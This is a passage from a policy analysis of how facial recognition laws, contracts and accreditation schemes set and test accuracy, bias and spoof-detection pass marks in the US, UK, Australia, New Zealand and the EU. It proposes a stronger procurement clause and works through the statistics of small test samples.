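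When that list appeared, Corsight's most recent submission was three years old, from mid-2022. The law required vendors to provide NIST's assessments every year but didn't expressly require them to submit their current version for a new test, so a vendor could arguably comply by sending the same score again. The directive required police to confirm with the vendor that they were running the approved algorithm, so the version check depended on the vendor's word.

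The law also named a programme that NIST renamed the following year. The change probably confused no officials, but a clause should refer to "the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation or its successor" in case NIST replaces the test.

### The 98% mark applied to British figures

A rule based on true positives can give a better score to settings that produce more false positives, as NPL's results for the Police National Database software show. These are NPL's figures and not NIST's, so they illustrate the rule but don't show how Virginia would have judged this product. At a threshold of 0.80, the software had a TPIR of 99.0% and an FPIR of 2.7%, and it passes. At 0.85, most of the false positives were gone, but TPIR was 97.4% and it fails. It also fails at 0.90, where it had no false positives and a TPIR of 91.9%. The best score comes from using no threshold, which ranked the right person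 first in 99.9% of searches but returns a stranger in every search for somebody who isn't in the database.

Virginia's condition on demographic variation might still have caught the problem at the 0.80 setting, depending on what "performance" means. The software clearly fails if performance includes false positives, which were far more common for Black women than for White people at that setting. But if performance means only true positives, the only kind the clause measures, the software passes, because its true positive identification rate (TPIR) differed by less than a percentage point between Asian, Black and White people. The condition would then count against the stricter setting of 0.90, where the TPIR gap between Asian and Black people was 11 points.

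Official and press summaries made the law sound clearer than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council describes the mark as 98% true positives "across all demographic groups", and Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports a maximum error rate of 2% regardless of group. The enacted text applies the 98% to a dataset as a whole. A separate mark for every group would have been easier to enforce than the law's requirement of "minimal performance variations", but without a limit on false positives, the software would still have passed at 0.80.

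### The case for a simple rule

One advantage of Virginia's clause is that small police departments can rely on testing they couldn't match themselves. The state also pays nothing for the test, NIST publishes the results, and a police chief with no technical staff can look up a product on a list. In *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the Security Industry Association, which represents vendors, adds that NIST compares products on equal terms and uses databases of up to 12 million images, as large as any that a Virginia police department would search. It also points out that some of NIST's tests simulate investigations.

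The clause came with other safeguards that reduce the harm from a false match. Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, could not track people in real time, and had to publish the names of their algorithms every year. The State Police's model policy had to include a check by a second examiner. A legislator could reasonably think a rough test of the software was enough when the law forbade police from relying on it alone. There was little experience to show whether that was right, because no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023–2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025).

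The trade association concedes that NIST's programme is "not currently configured to establish or certify an accuracy standard", but it understates the problem. NIST reports dozens of error rates for each algorithm, at thresholds chosen for comparing products. Somebody has to decide which of those rates matters for a police search, and Virginia's legislature left that decision to purchasing officials.

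Vendors had an interest in the rule too. Biometric Update cites a report by the news site Virginia Mercury that six lobbyists hired by Clearview AI helped drive the rewriting of the law. One of Clearview's algorithms was later on the approved list. The company had done well in NIST's tests, so it had probably earned its place. But a vendor that already has a good benchmark score has reason to prefer a law that requires one over a law that requires a field trial.

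Dacey Gilligan objects in *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* (Georgetown Law Technology Review) that Virginia's 98% threshold could still allow many misidentifications. Gilligan cites Florida, where an error rate of 0.1% could put eight people a month under wrongful investigation. The objection is right but understated, because the threshold is a true positive rate, which only limits the software to missing 2% of the people it should find. Misidentifications depend on false positives, for which Virginia set no limit. Gilligan wanted the governor to require research into fair use across different communities before police could start using the software. This would have meant a longer wait but might have produced a definition of "minimal".

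### Washington and Colorado: a right to test

A 2020 Washington State law requires agencies to test a system where they will use it and requires vendors to let outsiders test it, but it sets no passing score.

The Revised Code of Washington's *Testing* (2020) requires an agency to test face recognition "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Virginia's clause lacked this kind of evidence. However, the agency runs the test itself and must follow the developer's guidance for getting the best results. The law sets no pass mark, so an agency could deploy a system even if it recognised only half the people it should have during testing.

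The Revised Code of Washington's *Performance differences across subpopulations* (2020) says an agency must require its vendor to provide a programming interface, or another technical means of the vendor's choosing, that allows "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" for accuracy and for unfair performance differences between groups. These include groups defined by age and disability, which Virginia left out. If a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them.

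Outsiders who test a commercial service without permission risk breaching its terms of use, so a legal right to an interface is valuable. But the section has several gaps:

- It doesn't define "material" or "unfair", so a vendor can dispute whether the 90 days have begun.
- It doesn't require the interface to run the version and settings that the agency uses.
- The tester must give the vendor the method and data in enough detail to reproduce the test. This is fair to the vendor, which needs to find the fault, but it also lets the vendor train on the pictures.
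- It appoints no tester and provides no money for one.

The law firm Akin Gump, in *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*, adds that there is no enforcement mechanism if an agency responds inadequately to an independent test. It is also hard to know how much testing has taken place, because the section doesn't require testers to register or to publish their results. The best place to start looking is the *Facial Recognition* page of WaTech, the state's technology agency, which posts the notices and accountability reports that state agencies must file. Under the Revised Code of Washington (2020), an agency has to produce an accountability report before it buys a system, and the report must name the vendor and the version, so a researcher would at least know what to test.

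Colorado copied most of this in 2022 but added an exception. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Use of facial recognition service* waives both the test in operational conditions and the interface if the vendor "is a participant" in NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. The vendor doesn't need any particular score, so the developer of the least accurate algorithm in the test qualifies. A developer that submitted one algorithm to NIST and sells the state another also qualifies.

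The exception also accepts a benchmark on stored pictures in place of a field test, which is risky. Corsight took part in NIST's test, but its software later recognised only 50.7% of the actors in the Cambridge trial in Chelmsford. This section would not require a Colorado agency buying from such a vendor to find out how the software performs in the field.

The exception was not in the printed bill. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2022) contains the wording, and a hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2022) records that Senator Hansen, who introduced the bill with Senator Buckner, handed out the amendment in committee. A representative of the Security Industry Association testified against the bill there, though that doesn't establish that the industry asked for the exception. A reasonable argument for the exception is that a vendor already under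 NIST's scrutiny shouldn't have to build a separate interface for one state. A better compromise would have exempted only the interface, and only for the version that NIST had tested.

### Britain: a duty to ask about bias

In Britain, the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires police to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, but it sets no limit on error rates. A force can meet the duty and still buy a system with unequal error rates if it has properly investigated and weighed them.

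The leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that it did not release the force from its own duty. The force lost on this point because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

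The judgment gives a buyer a strong reason to insist on evidence before signing, but it doesn't show that the buyer needs the training data. A police force can measure error rates by running pictures through the software, as NPL later did with an NEC algorithm that South Wales Police use, and the results are more informative than a list of the developer's training photographs. A contract should therefore guarantee the ability to test as its first priority and details of the training data as its second.

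Buyers of other kinds of software have the same difficulty. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited how Barcelona's public employment agency uses a commercial platform to find job candidates. Neither the agency nor the auditors could see how the platform matched and ranked people, or any fairness tests the vendor had run. Galdón-Clavell's firm sells such audits, but the result is useful to any buyer. Using about 497,000 entries in the agency's own records, the auditors could still show that, in the middle salary range, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. The platform kept no record of the people its searches had left out, so nobody could check whether it had treated them fairly. A purchasing clause should therefore cover logs as well as access to the software.

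The equality duty does little to ensure that evidence is good. Essex Police listed test results in their equality assessment, as the duty encourages, but those results were poorly suited to street cameras. A judge decides whether such evidence is good enough, but only if somebody sues.

Parliament has not yet passed a statute on police face recognition. According to POST, the government proposed a new legal framework in December 2025 and closed its consultation the following February. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office has since promised legislation and an independent oversight body. Until that law is in force, police rely on common law, general legislation, codes of practice and their own policies.

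Purchases are going ahead before new law is in place. POST reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live cameras in March 2026, and that in January the Home Office announced plans to buy 40 more camera vans so that every force could have them. Because the purchase is central, one contract could set error limits for the whole country without a new statute. The Home Office will find it much harder to impose a test on a supplier it has already paid.

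### Federal rules in the United States

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The first, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, which includes many uses of biometric identification, before using it. An agency that can't access the vendor's model or data must test in another way, such as by querying the service and observing the results. This is close to the position in *Bridges*, since a vendor's secrecy doesn't excuse the buyer from testing. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers contracts and directs agencies to secure the means to monitor performance after the purchase. Neither memorandum sets an error rate for face recognition. A December 2025 memorandum concerned bias in large language models, so it doesn't help buyers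 of face search systems.

A bill in Congress would go much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), which Ted Lieu introduced that July, would require three kinds of test for police systems:

- Every year, NIST would run a benchmark designed for law enforcement, using the algorithms police actually have, pictures of the quality they actually submit and databases as large as theirs.
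- Before police began to use a new system, an independent tester would measure its accuracy and any significant differences by race, ethnicity, gender or age.
- Every year, an independent body would test the complete system in the field, including the effect of the people who review its matches.

The bill fixes most of what was wrong with Virginia's clause. It defines operational testing to include both false positives and false negatives at the settings police typically use, and the testing would also measure how much results vary between users. The bill would also require courts to exclude evidence obtained through unlawful use, let people subjected to such use sue for at least $50,000 per violation, and take away 15% of a federal police grant from a state that substantially failed to comply.

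The bill requires "a sufficiently high level of accuracy" and leaves the number to a later rule. That is sensible because software improves faster than Congress can amend a law, and because the bill requires consultation with experts from civil rights groups, the police, public defence and forensic science. But one subsection has NIST decide whether a system is accurate enough, while another has the Justice Department's civil rights division define what accurate enough means. NIST has never certified products, so the bill would work better if it clearly limited NIST to measuring accuracy and had the Justice Department set the minimum.

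Cost is the other weakness. The bill authorises $5 million a year for NIST but no money for the annual field tests. If 500 police agencies each paid $100,000 for a test (invented figures), they would spend $50 million a year. Agencies that use the same product in similar conditions could share a test, but the bill does not expressly provide for this. Small agencies would probably stop using face recognition, which some of the bill's supporters might welcome.

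### A weak clause rewritten

Many contracts contain something like this:

> The software must have been evaluated by NIST, be at least 98% accurate on relevant data and show minimal variation between demographic groups. The supplier must confirm compliance every year.

The version below is for a national purchase of software that searches custody photographs. The numbers are suggestions.

> 1. This clause applies to the software version and match threshold recorded in Schedule A. The same threshold applies to everyone.
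> 2. The supplier may bid only if NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or its successor, has published 1:N results for the version on offer. The authority uses these results only to draw up a shortlist.
> 3. A laboratory that the authority appoints and pays shall test the software on camera stills that the supplier has never held, against a database as large as the authority expects to search during the contract.
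> 4. The software shall return a false candidate in no more than 0.5% of searches for people who are not in the database, and the right person in at least 95% of searches for people who are.
> 5. For each group in Schedule B, the software shall return a false candidate in no more than 1% of searches for members who are not in the database. The true positive identification rates of any two groups shall differ by no more than 5 percentage points.
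> 6. The software meets a limit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within it. A picture that the software cannot process counts as a search that returned nobody.
> 7. The supplier shall give the laboratory, and any other tester the authority names, an interface to the same version at the same settings, with complete logs. The supplier need not disclose source code.
> 8. If the software misses a limit, the authority shall not use it or pay for it. The supplier may correct the fault and have the software retested once, on new pictures. After a second failure the authority may end the contract without compensation.
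> 9. The supplier shall not install a new version or change the threshold until the authority has agreed in writing and decided whether to repeat the test.
> 10. The authority shall publish the full results within 60 days of the test.

The sixth item makes the test expensive. With 600 people in a group, software could return at most one false candidate and still meet the 1% limit. A product with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass for any one group 88% of the time but for all six of NPL's groups only 46% of the time, so good products would often fail by chance. With 1,200 people per group, the software could return up to five false candidates, and the same product would pass for all six groups 99% of the time. This larger test would need 7,200 people, about 18 times as many as NPL recruited. The laboratory can search for each person twice, once with their photograph in the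 database and once without it, but it still has to recruit all 7,200. A single national test might be affordable even if 43 local ones were not.

Before publishing the limits, a buyer should also test a few products against them. Stills from real cameras may be too poor for any software to find 95% of people while keeping false candidates within the limit. In that case the buyer can set a minimum quality for the pictures officers submit, or drop the threshold and limit the length of the candidate list. Either is better than signing a contract with limits everybody knows the supplier will miss, because officials will then be tempted to overlook the failure.

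The two clauses give different results when applied to NPL's figures for the Police National Database software, although those figures come from clean photographs and a much smaller database. The software passes the weak clause at a threshold of 0.80 but fails it at 0.85. It fails the strong clause at 0.80 because 2.7% of searches for people not in the database returned a false candidate. At 0.85 the measured rates meet both limits in the fourth item, but the software still fails because the false-candidate rate for Black women was 1.2%. The supplier would have to look for a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 that met every limit, or offer a newer version of its product.

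## Accreditation schemes and their pass marks

A test clause in a contract protects one buyer, who has to organise the test and often pay for it. In an accreditation scheme, a service passes the tests once, and any agency, bank or employer can rely on the result. The schemes below mostly cover online identity checks, in which a person takes a selfie and software compares it with the photograph in a passport or driving licence. This is verification (1:1), so the schemes limit the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). They also test presentation attack detection (PAD), because an impostor can hold a mask or somebody else's picture up to the camera.

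### From a standard to an accreditation

A standards body such as ISO publishes a test method. A national accreditation body checks that a laboratory can use the method competently, normally against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory tests the product and writes a report. An assessor compares the report and other evidence with the scheme's rules. An authority then decides whether to accredit the service and on what conditions, and can later withdraw the accreditation.

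Each of these steps establishes something narrow. ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation covers only particular kinds of test, and the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) notes that a laboratory accredited for soil testing couldn't test face recognition under that accreditation. Everyone in the chain, including the laboratory, may do their job well and still approve a poor product if the pass mark is low or the test is too small to reveal the faults.

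### Who may test in Australia

The Australian Government's *Digital ID (Accreditation) Data Standards 2024* set out the tests for identity service providers, the companies and agencies that check people's identities online. The tester must be external to the provider and its corporate group, and must have had no part in designing, building or running the service. It needs experienced staff, a laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers biometric testing, and an approved policy for working with human volunteers. Laboratories accredited under an American programme that NIST manages ordinarily qualify without a separate Australian process.

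A provider hires its own tester and, under the Australian Government's *Digital ID (Accreditation) Rules 2024*, sends the test reports to the Digital ID Regulator with its application. The regulator may accredit the provider only if the documents show that it will be able to comply with the rules, so the decision depends heavily on the quality of the reports.

The tests a provider needs depend on where it gets the official photograph. If its own software compares the selfie with the picture in a passport chip or on a photographed licence, a laboratory must measure that software's accuracy. The provider can instead send the selfie to the government's Face Verification Service, which compares it with the photograph on file and usually returns only yes or no. The provider must then show that its pictures are good enough and that the connection works reliably, and it still needs a PAD test. These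 standards don't require anyone to measure the accuracy of the government's matching software, even though a false match there would help an impostor just as much.

A photographed licence may also be forged, in which case even a perfect match does not prove identity. Australia allows document-checking software to accept at most 1% of forgeries and reject at most 1% of genuine documents. The American guidelines from NIST allow up to 10% for each.

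### Twelve types of fake

For the PAD test, the Australian Government requires at least six simple and six harder types of fake. A layperson can make a simple one within a day, using standard equipment and easily obtained material, such as a photograph from social media. A harder one takes up to a week, some expertise and perhaps specialised equipment. The provider's assessments of its fraud and security risks help determine which types the laboratory uses. At least ten people must take part, and each type of fake must cover at least three of them. The laboratory must test the complete system with the settings the provider will use in practice.

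The test excludes the hardest attacks. The Australian Government says it may add them if laboratories can carry them out at reasonable cost or if criminals start using them more often. Excluding them keeps the test affordable, but accreditation offers little assurance against a well-funded attacker with a custom-made mask.

The pass mark is an attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) of 0% for every type, so the detector must not accept a single fake. If it accepts one, the laboratory retests that type, and the provider may reconfigure the detector first. One harder type may have an APCER of up to 5% if all the others are at zero. The laboratory must then rate the risk and recommend ways to reduce it. The provider must respond in writing, and may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative action.

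The APCER limit for each type of fake is looser, at 10%, when people use a provider's own face or voice recognition to log in to an existing account. The difference is reasonable because the user also needs a particular device, so an impostor would have to steal that device as well as fake the face or voice.

### What zero errors prove

The strictness of a 0% error rate as a pass mark depends on how many times the laboratory tries each fake. The Data Standards set a minimum number of people and types of fake, but no minimum number of attempts. If each type covers three people and the laboratory tries each fake once, it makes three attempts per type. The table assumes that the attempts are independent and use one simple type of fake, and that the detector catches them all.

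| Attempts | Highest true APCER consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Chance of passing if the true APCER is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |

A detector that is slightly weak against all twelve types will probably fail. If it misses 5% of each type and the laboratory makes ten attempts per type, it has only a 0.2% chance of getting through all 120 attempts without an error. A test this small is much worse at finding a detector that is excellent against eleven types but weak against the twelfth, even though an impostor needs only that one type.

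Under the 5% allowance, a single extra attempt can also change the result. In a test with 19 attempts, one accepted fake gives an APCER of 5.3%, which is above the limit. With 20 attempts, it gives exactly 5%, which the rules allow for one harder type. If the detector's true APCER for that type is 5% and it catches every fake of the other types, its chance of passing without a retest rises from 38% with 19 attempts to 74% with 20.

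Retesting makes passing easier too. Suppose a detector accepts 5% of a simple type of fake, and the laboratory makes 30 attempts. The detector has a 21% chance of passing the first test. If the laboratory retests the unchanged detector, the chance of at least one pass rises to 38% after two tests and 52% after three. The Data Standards don't limit the number of supplementary tests.

There are good reasons to allow a second chance. The Australian Government points out that these detectors are probabilistic, so a strange result may never recur, and a provider that has fixed a fault should be able to prove it. But the supplementary test covers only the types that failed, so a new configuration that stops paper masks could make the detector worse at spotting video replays without anyone noticing. After any change to the detector, the laboratory should repeat all twelve types with newly made fakes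 and report every round to the regulator. It could also double the number of attempts in the second round, which in the example above would reduce the chance of passing within two rounds from 38% to 25%.

A detector can also accept 0% of fakes if it is set so strictly that it rejects many genuine users. The Data Standards set no limit on how many genuine users it may reject. If it rejects 10% of them and the matching software then rejects 3% of the rest, 12.7% of genuine users fail the check, even though the service meets every numerical limit. A scheme that requires zero accepted fakes therefore also needs a limit on rejected genuine users.

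### Australia's matching test

Section 2.5 of the Australian Government's Data Standards requires face-comparison software to have a false match rate of at most 0.01% and a false non-match rate of at most 3%. The tester must establish both "with a minimum 90% confidence interval", so a measured rate just below the limit isn't enough.

If the software makes no false matches, a tester needs about 23,000 independent comparisons to have 90% confidence that its FMR is at most 0.01%. Ignoring the overlap between pairs, the tester can get that many by comparing photographs of 216 people with one another. Software exactly at the limit would still have a 10% chance of making no false matches in this test. If the 90% refers to a two-sided interval, with 5% at each end, the test needs 246 people. The wording of section 2.5 doesn't make clear which is meant. It should, because a laboratory that chooses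 the easier reading can offer a cheaper test.

A product can fail the FNMR test even if its true FNMR is well below the 3% limit. If 216 people each make one attempt, the software may reject at most two of them. A product with a true FNMR of 1% would pass only 63% of the time, and one with a true FNMR of 2% would pass 19% of the time. A larger test reduces this risk for good products. The confidence requirement therefore gives vendors a reason to pay for more volunteers, but they have a reason to want fewer attempts with fakes, where no errors are allowed.

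The volunteers must include people with disabilities and people of various ages, genders and ethnicities, but section 2.5 limits only the overall error rates. If a tenth of users have an FNMR of 10% and everyone else has 1%, the overall rate is 1.9%, and the software can pass if the test is large enough. Diverse volunteers make the average more realistic but don't ensure that anyone looks at the results for each group.

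### Pass marks in other schemes

The table compares Australia's pass marks with those of NIST, New Zealand and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless login. FIDO's figures come from its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) and cover its certification of remote face checks. New Zealand's come from Biometric Update's *New Zealand sets thresholds for liveness detection in rules defining trusted assurance*.

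| Scheme | False matches | Genuine users rejected | Fakes accepted | Confidence level for matching | Demographic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.01% | 3% | 0% for each type, or up to 5% for one harder type | At least 90% | Diverse volunteers required, but no limits by group |
| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | 0.01% | 1% | Below 7% | None in the biometric requirements | Mandatory, with limits by group |
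| FIDO level 1 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each type, below 4% overall | 80% | Optional |
| FIDO level 2 | 0.033% | 5% with a digital photograph, 7% with a photographed document | 7% for each type, below 4% overall | 80% | Optional |
| New Zealand | Below 0.01%, or a trained person compares the faces | No limit reported | 5% at standard assurance, 1% at higher levels | None reported | None reported |

The columns are not fully comparable because the schemes count errors differently. FIDO counts a rejection only when a whole transaction fails, which may include several attempts, but it also counts people whose face the camera never captured. Australia's FNMR leaves out failed captures. Australia's APCER counts every fake that gets past the detector, while NIST and FIDO count only those that the matching software also accepts. A crude mask that passes the detector but resembles nobody would count as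 an error in Australia but not under NIST or FIDO.

Other schemes don't fit easily into the table. India's certification of devices for Aadhaar, its national identity system, includes a 5,000-person test. A minority making up 2% of that sample would number 100 people, four times as many as all the volunteers for FIDO level 1. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of non-EU travellers at the border, has its own accuracy rules. Because the EU runs the system itself, these rules work more like performance terms in a contract than like a test that vendors pass to enter a market.

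### FIDO certification

A FIDO level 1 certificate requires a test with only 25 people. Comparing them with one another gives 300 pairs, which is enough to support a false match rate of 1% but far too few to support 0.01%. The vendor must therefore supply its own data for the 0.01% claim, and the laboratory checks that its own test results don't contradict it. The laboratory's pass mark is 1 in 100, even when a buyer sees "1 in 10,000" next to a level 1 certificate.

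Level 2 requires a test with 100 people, which gives 4,950 pairs. If there are no false matches, the FIDO Alliance calculates an upper limit of 0.0325%, just under the pass mark of 0.033%. This result passes only because FIDO accepts 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit would be about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,650. FIDO justifies the lower confidence level by arguing that vendors aim well below the pass mark to avoid failing by bad luck. This is plausible for an established company that knows its error rates, but a newcomer with a mediocre product may take the test in the hope of passing by chance.

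The volunteers are also easier to recognise than many real users. They must be experienced with the system and motivated to succeed, they may practise first, and none are under 18.

The optional demographic test needs 245 people and measures only how often genuine users are rejected. Each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups must have a rejection rate below 6%. A product could therefore pass with a rate of 1% in one group and 5.9% in another. FIDO chose a fixed limit because each group may contain only about 50 people, too few to measure small differences reliably. Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability* describes the programme as the only one to integrate face matching, liveness detection and bias testing, but a certificate shows that the vendor took the bias test only if it lists the test.

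FIDO has a separate programme for components such as fingerprint sensors in phones, with levels 1, 1+, 2 and 2+. The summary table sets a false match limit of 0.01% for levels 1+ and 2+, but the text of the same document sets it for levels 2 and 2+. The table must be right, since level 2 testing uses only 25 people. A government that copies FIDO levels into a tender should also state the error rates.

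### NIST's guidelines and Kantara's assessments

NIST wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* for federal agencies and the services they use. These services must have independent bodies test their matching and PAD software periodically, including across demographic groups, and must publish at least a summary of the results. They must also assess performance in conditions substantially similar to real use, with the devices people are expected to have. Together with the 25% limit on differences between groups, these rules are stronger on fairness than those of any other scheme in the table.

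The biometric requirements don't give a confidence level, which weakens the numerical limits. Suppose software has a true FMR of 1 in 5,000, twice the permitted rate. In a test with 10,000 independent comparisons, it has a 41% chance of making no more than one false match and appearing to comply. The guidelines require tests to follow the ISO/IEC standards, so the report should at least give the size of the test, but an assessor still has to decide whether it was large enough.

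The limit on fakes is also far looser than the limit on false matches. If 10,000 impostors each try once with their own face, an FMR of 0.01% lets in about one, but almost 700 get in if they all use a type of fake that succeeds just under 7% of the time. A serious fraudster will therefore prefer using a fake to hoping for a chance match. Someone who fails can usually try again, and five independent attempts at 7% would give about a 30% chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a mask that failed once will probably fail again.

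Some services also search their existing users to check whether an applicant has already registered under another name. For these searches, NIST limits the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 1 in 1,000 and requires a test database at least 90% as large as the real one. A service with 10 million users therefore needs a test database of at least 9 million records. A person must review any match before it can block an applicant.

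NIST sets these requirements but doesn't certify services against them. The Kantara Initiative, a private organisation, certifies them using criteria that turn each volume of the guidelines into "things an assessor can check", as its communications lead put it in Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Its criteria for the current version, Revision 4, came out in 2026 and cover attacks that feed a false image directly into the software, bypassing the camera.

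Certificates issued against Revision 3 remain valid until the service's next three-yearly assessment. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara publishes Service Assessment Criteria for Identity Assurance Framework*, Kantara encourages services to move to the new identity-checking criteria at renewal but doesn't require it. Two services can hold Kantara certificates while meeting different rules, so a buyer should ask which revision a certificate covers. NIST has also tightened its FMR requirement for biometric logins from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and to alignment with schemes such as FIDO's.

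### Supplier assurance in New Zealand

In 2026, New Zealand raised its pass mark for detecting fakes. Its earlier rules required software to stop 90% of attacks and comply with the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attack detection (PAD), according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand Digital Identity Services Trust Framework goes live this week*. The new rules require 95% at the standard level of assurance and 99% at the strong and very strong levels. They also cover injected images, which Australia's PAD test doesn't expressly mention.

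The evidence can be much weaker, however. A provider may support its figure with "documented testing results or supplier assurance". For an audit, it must be able to produce a description of the test conditions, the attacks and the results, but the company that made the software may have run the test. Australia requires an external laboratory for this testing. Showing with 95% confidence that software stops at least 99% of attacks takes about 300 attempts without an error. A supplier whose software stopped all 20 attacks in a test could report 100%, and an auditor would have to notice that the test was far too small.

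An average can also hide a serious weakness. If a supplier tries 20 types of fake equally often, and one type always works while the others always fail, the software has stopped 95% of attacks. It would still fail in Australia, where software has to pass against each type separately. The wording that Biometric Update quotes from the New Zealand rules doesn't require a separate result for each type.

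Supplier assurance can avoid paying twice to test the same component, because many small providers buy their face-checking software from a specialist that has already paid for a laboratory test. The case for it is strongest when the supplier hands over the laboratory's report. New Zealand could keep most of the savings by accepting assurance only if it includes an external report on the version and settings the provider uses.

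Since 1 July 2026, businesses subject to anti-money-laundering rules may rely on an accredited service alone to verify a customer's name and date of birth, under a new code described in Digital Identity NZ's *What the new AML/CFT Identity Verification Code means for digital identity* (2026). A fake that gets past one accredited provider could therefore open accounts with several businesses. The Public Service Commission's *Summary of Feedback on Rules Amendments 2026 1* defers guidance on biometric accuracy and on how often to re-verify people.

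### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates biometric products across the whole market but sets no error rates. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. The high-risk category includes systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that search a crowd for faces on a watchlist, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. It therefore covers police cameras, which no Australian digital identity test does, but not the selfie checks that Australia tests closely.

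Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, someone must assess whether it complies with the Act. Article 43 sets out who does this for biometric systems.

| Situation | Who assesses the system |
|---|---|
| The provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the European Commission, that cover the requirements | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
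| No such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work |
| The system needs an outside assessment and is for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, a public regulator, in place of the notified body |

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. Work on these standards, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, fell behind schedule. This delay was a major reason why amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for these biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until the EU lists the necessary standards, a provider can't choose to assess its own system against them.

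*Personal identification* (2026), a final draft from the standards body CEN, covers requirements for face biometric products. It is a technical specification, which is less formal than a European standard, so it can't serve as a harmonised standard, but it may still be useful in contracts.

Once good standards exist, vendors of face recognition for crowds will be able to assess their own systems, so outside scrutiny may decrease just as it becomes easier to carry out well. The argument for self-assessment is that detailed standards leave less to judge and that a shortage of notified bodies could keep good products off the market. This is reasonable for systems with modest risks, but weak for cameras that can lead police to stop people. Police buyers should require an external test in the contract even where the Act allows self-assessment.

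### What buyers gain and what they may misread

Accreditation saves work. A small charity or council can't recruit 216 volunteers and make twelve kinds of mask to test a product. Schemes can also reuse each other's work, as Australia does when it accepts laboratories accredited in the United States. Shared pass marks let a buyer rule out weak products quickly, provided the products hold the same certificate at the same level.

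Applicants choose their own laboratory, and Australia does not fix the number of attempts with each fake, so a provider can look for an undemanding laboratory without anyone breaking a rule. A regulator can remove most of this advantage by fixing the number of attempts. Assigning the laboratory would go further, although there may be few to choose from. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that two laboratories could perform the test when FIDO launched its face certification.

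Fees can also keep small companies out. New Zealand dealt with this by making accreditation free for the first two years, as Biometric Update's *New Zealand trust framework looks to onboard digital ID providers* reports. Public money would be better spent on laboratory tests than on waiving an application fee while accepting the supplier's own figures.

Accreditation rules can become outdated, as products do. Australia's Data Standards refer to the editions of the ISO standards that were in force when the scheme began, so a new edition has no effect until the government amends the Data Standards. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) describes a quicker arrangement for government bodies' security controls, in which changes to the government's own security framework apply automatically after three months. Automatic updates are riskier for a pass mark, because a committee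 outside the government could change who qualifies. A fixed date for reviewing the biometric tests would be safer, especially as new kinds of fake appear every year.

Buyers can most easily read too much into a certificate when they are assessing fairness. Under the schemes' rules, a product could hold Australian accreditation without meeting separate limits for any demographic group, or a FIDO certificate without taking the optional test. NIST's requirement to publish results across demographic groups is the best of these models, because buyers can check the results for the groups they serve. Other schemes could adopt it at little cost where the laboratory has already recruited diverse volunteers. With 216 people, many of the group results would be too uncertain to support a pass mark, but a regulator could publish them with the number of people in each group and require a larger test where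 a gap looks serious.

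## Moratoriums that end when evidence is produced

An accreditation scheme keeps weak products out while approved ones stay in use, whereas a moratorium stops the use of all of them. Test results matter under a moratorium only if they are among the conditions for lifting it.

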